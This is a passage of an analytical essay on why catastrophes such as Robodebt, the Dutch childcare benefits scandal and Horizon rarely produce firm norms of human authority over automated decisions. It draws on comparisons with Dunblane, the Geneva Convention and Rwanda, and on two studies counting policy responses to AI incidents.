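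Opposition explains the American failure to tighten national gun laws after Sandy Hook better than the nature of the harm does. In March 1996 a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, and by the end of 1997 Parliament had banned almost all private handguns in Great Britain. The two crimes were very similar, but British handgun owners were few and had little political influence, and no constitutional right protected them.

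Each of these five conditions applies to the scandals in part, and the answer often depends on which rule one has in mind.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain from act to bodily harm | Weak: debt and distress, and suicides that bereaved families linked to the letters | Weak: families lost income and went into debt over years | Partial: innocent people went to prison, but courts stood between the software and the sentence |
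| Clear rule | Clear on averaging, vague on human authority | Clear on nationality, vague on the "human touch" | Clear on proving computer evidence, nothing on who decides |
| Lasting organization that polices it | The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend but cannot compel | The data protection authority can issue fines, mainly over personal data | None for computer evidence |
| Ready solution | No draft law when attention peaked | A hardship clause, proposed in 2004 | A disclosure rule, proposed in 2020 |
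| Weak or divided opposition | Weak on ending averaging, strong on restricting new systems | Weak on compensation, strong on ending profiling | Weak on quashing convictions, strong on changing the presumption |

The clear rules in the table are all narrower than a norm of human authority over automated decisions. The rules on averaging and nationality have done fairly well, but the British rule on proof has not passed. A scandal may therefore leave a firm norm against its particular abuse and only a vague one about human authority over computers.

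### When the government has to bind itself

Thalidomide's maker and Exxon were private-sector companies, so Congress could regulate them without giving up much itself, and its members took the credit. In the three scandals, the wrongdoer was a government department, a tax authority or a state-owned company. A government that adopts a rule on human authority restricts its own officials, pays for extra staff and gives up some of the money that automation would have saved.

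The six catastrophes roughly fit this distinction. Congress took between ten and seventeen months to regulate drug companies and tanker owners. The states that make the rules on nuclear weapons and mass atrocities must also obey them, and those rules came late or remain weak. Regulating others can also fail if they are well organized, as American gun law shows.

The Geneva Convention is the awkward case, because governments bound their own armies within five years of the Battle of Solferino. Finnemore and Sikkink chose the laws of war as an example because such norms limit states in a field they consider essential to their sovereignty. Reciprocity is probably part of the explanation. An army that spared the enemy's wounded could hope for the same treatment of its own, whereas a benefits department can expect no similar return from the people it pays.

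Budgets make self-restraint harder still. Suppose a benefit system produces a million results a year, and a proper human check costs €30 each. A minister who orders the checks must find €30 million this year. Without them, the system sends false debts of €3,000 to 20,000 people:

20,000 × €3,000 = €60 million

The checks are worth twice their cost if they would have caught these debts. But the department's accounts show the €60 million as money recovered until somebody proves the debts false. It becomes a cost only if the victims win, perhaps ten years later and under a different minister. The Dutch state has since paid billions in compensation and would have saved money by treating parents fairly, but the officials who first decided to be strict did not have that bill to consider.

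Penalties also have much less force against a state. A shipping company's owners lose money when a court makes the company pay for a spill, but when the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority, public money only moved from one part of the state to another. The fine did embarrass the managers and leave a formal finding that others could cite. A parliament can also repeal or rewrite the rules it has made for its own administration, as Britain's did when it loosened the limits on automated decisions.

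Governments have an advantage when they regulate themselves because they can order their own departments to comply without passing a law or defeating an industry lobby. Britain did so when it required departments to publish records of their algorithms, but few records appeared. Departments can easily neglect such orders, particularly when the people who gave them do not want to find breaches.

An outside body can help, but Ambrosetti's study of the United Nations suggests it will not be enough. He argues that scholars of norms focus on campaigners and public shame and neglect the sanctions that members of a group impose on one another. An official who follows a newly promoted norm may break an older one that her colleagues hold. He draws on the recollections of Michael Barnett, who worked at the American mission to the UN during the Rwandan genocide. Barnett and his colleagues had seen American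 troops withdraw from Somalia after heavy losses, and feared that another defeat would destroy the UN's credibility with the countries that supplied its soldiers and money. They thought protecting the organization was the responsible thing to do. If so, the diplomats who let the peacekeepers leave may have been following a norm of their own, whatever they privately believed about saving lives.

This is one participant's account of one crisis, and diplomats do different work from caseworkers. But it fits the Australian officials who tried hard to please their ministers and the Dutch ones who gave up on a milder repayment rule. An official with the legal power to change a computer's result will seldom use it if her manager judges her by the money she recovers and her colleagues see an override as softness. The norm would have taken hold in such an office when an official who signed a debt without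 reading the file lost her colleagues' respect.

### The catastrophes nobody remembers

Choosing famous catastrophes seriously biases the sample, because people tend to remember the ones that changed something. Suppose that 10 of 100 disasters founded a norm, and that all 10 had a determined campaigner like Dunant, but so did 50 of the other 90. Only 10 of the 60 disasters with a campaigner then founded a norm. Campaigners still matter in this example, because none of the 40 disasters without one founded a norm, but a historian who studied only the 10 would overestimate their effect.

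Rwanda and the school shootings do not remove the problem, since they are famous failures. Michigan's false fraud findings are closer to the typical disaster, because they remained almost unknown in the countries that could have learned from them. Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Each condition can be met or not, which gives 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

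*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger and less selected sample of AI and automation failures. It examines what followed 1,060 incidents, which were all the complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public repository run by volunteers. The researchers read the entries and identified 671 in which something tangible had followed, such as a refund, a redesign or a change of policy. From a random 200 of these, they drew up a list of ten kinds of response, ranging from public outcry to changes in the law. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to go through the summary and linked articles for every incident, first listing who had done what and then judging whether each kind of response had occurred.

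A change in law or policy followed 79 incidents, or 7.45 per cent. Regulators and government bodies led 54 of these changes and AI companies 29, with some overlap. The total includes both new criminal laws, such as those Taiwan and South Korea passed against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), and changes companies made to their own rules, such as TikTok's translation of its privacy policy into Dutch. Without the changes that only companies made, the share falls to about 5 per cent. By comparison, the party responsible made a public statement, such as an apology or a denial, in 51 per cent of incidents, and somebody investigated in 34 per cent.

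These figures are rough, and the true share could be well above or below 7 per cent. Human coders checked the model's labels for 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response, and agreed with 19 of the 20 for law and policy. But only ten of those 20 were incidents without such a change, compared with about 980 in the whole repository. If the one mistake was among those ten and the same error rate held across the repository, the model would have mislabelled nearly a hundred incidents, more than the total number of changes it found.

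The repository introduces other errors. It depends mainly on news reports, so it contains too many prominent cases, which are the most likely to bring a response, and it misses changes that organizations made quietly. Incidents from 2024 had little time to lead to a law before the study ended. Most entries are nothing like a catastrophe, and they range from a photo filter that favoured European features to the suicide of a boy who had become attached to a chatbot. Counting by incident also hides the combined effect of many incidents, since one law may respond to dozens of them, none of which would have been enough alone.

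The study is still a useful starting point for expectations. Each of the three scandals led to some change in law or policy, so all three would fall within the 7 per cent. That is unsurprising for events that ruined thousands of lives and in one case brought down a government. But the threshold is low, because a single department's revision of its own policy would count. Norms that spread beyond the organization at fault must be much rarer.

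A second study helps to explain which failures lead to demands for new law. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in another collection, the AI Incident Database, and found recorded formal responses to only 48, or 5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues' figure of 51 per cent is much higher mainly because they counted any statement, whereas a formal response has to acknowledge the incident. Contrary to what Richards and colleagues expected, a known culprit did not make accountability more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. Demand for legislation was strongest after incidents in which nobody could identify the culprit, most of which involved deepfakes.

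Richards and colleagues warn that media coverage distorts their sample, so the pattern is only suggestive, though it does fit the six catastrophes. The victim of a deepfake is plainly innocent, the rule can be a simple prohibition, few people defend the practice, and a government that bans it restricts strangers. Automated benefit decisions differ on every point. The state knows exactly who built the system, the victims are under suspicion, the rule is hard to state, and the department that would have to obey it has a good argument about cost.

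### Passing a law and learning from it

Even an exact count of new laws would exaggerate how much officials learn from catastrophes, because many laws passed after a disaster only send more money to existing institutions. DeLeo and colleagues therefore do not accept a new law as proof of learning. They distinguish instrumental learning, in which officials adjust the tools they use to reach the same goal, from social learning, in which officials change their idea of what the problem is.

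Most of the reforms since the three scandals show instrumental learning at best. Australia's home-care tool has the legal basis that Robodebt lacked, but the formula's result still overrides the judgment of the person applying it. Dutch agencies test their profiles but still begin by asking which claimants to suspect, and the British Act on Horizon convictions did not change the rules on computer evidence. The Dutch proposal to stop punishing honest mistakes comes closest to social learning. It assumes that many wrong claims result from confusion, which the campaign against fraud after 2013 treated as a sign of guilt.

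Learning is easier to see in what an organization does later. After 1962 the FDA also reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and removed many that did not work. An equivalent for automated decisions would be a government that examined the systems it already runs and switched off those whose results no official can change. Dutch ministries have searched their algorithms for indicators of origin, but no government is known to have reviewed its systems for human authority.
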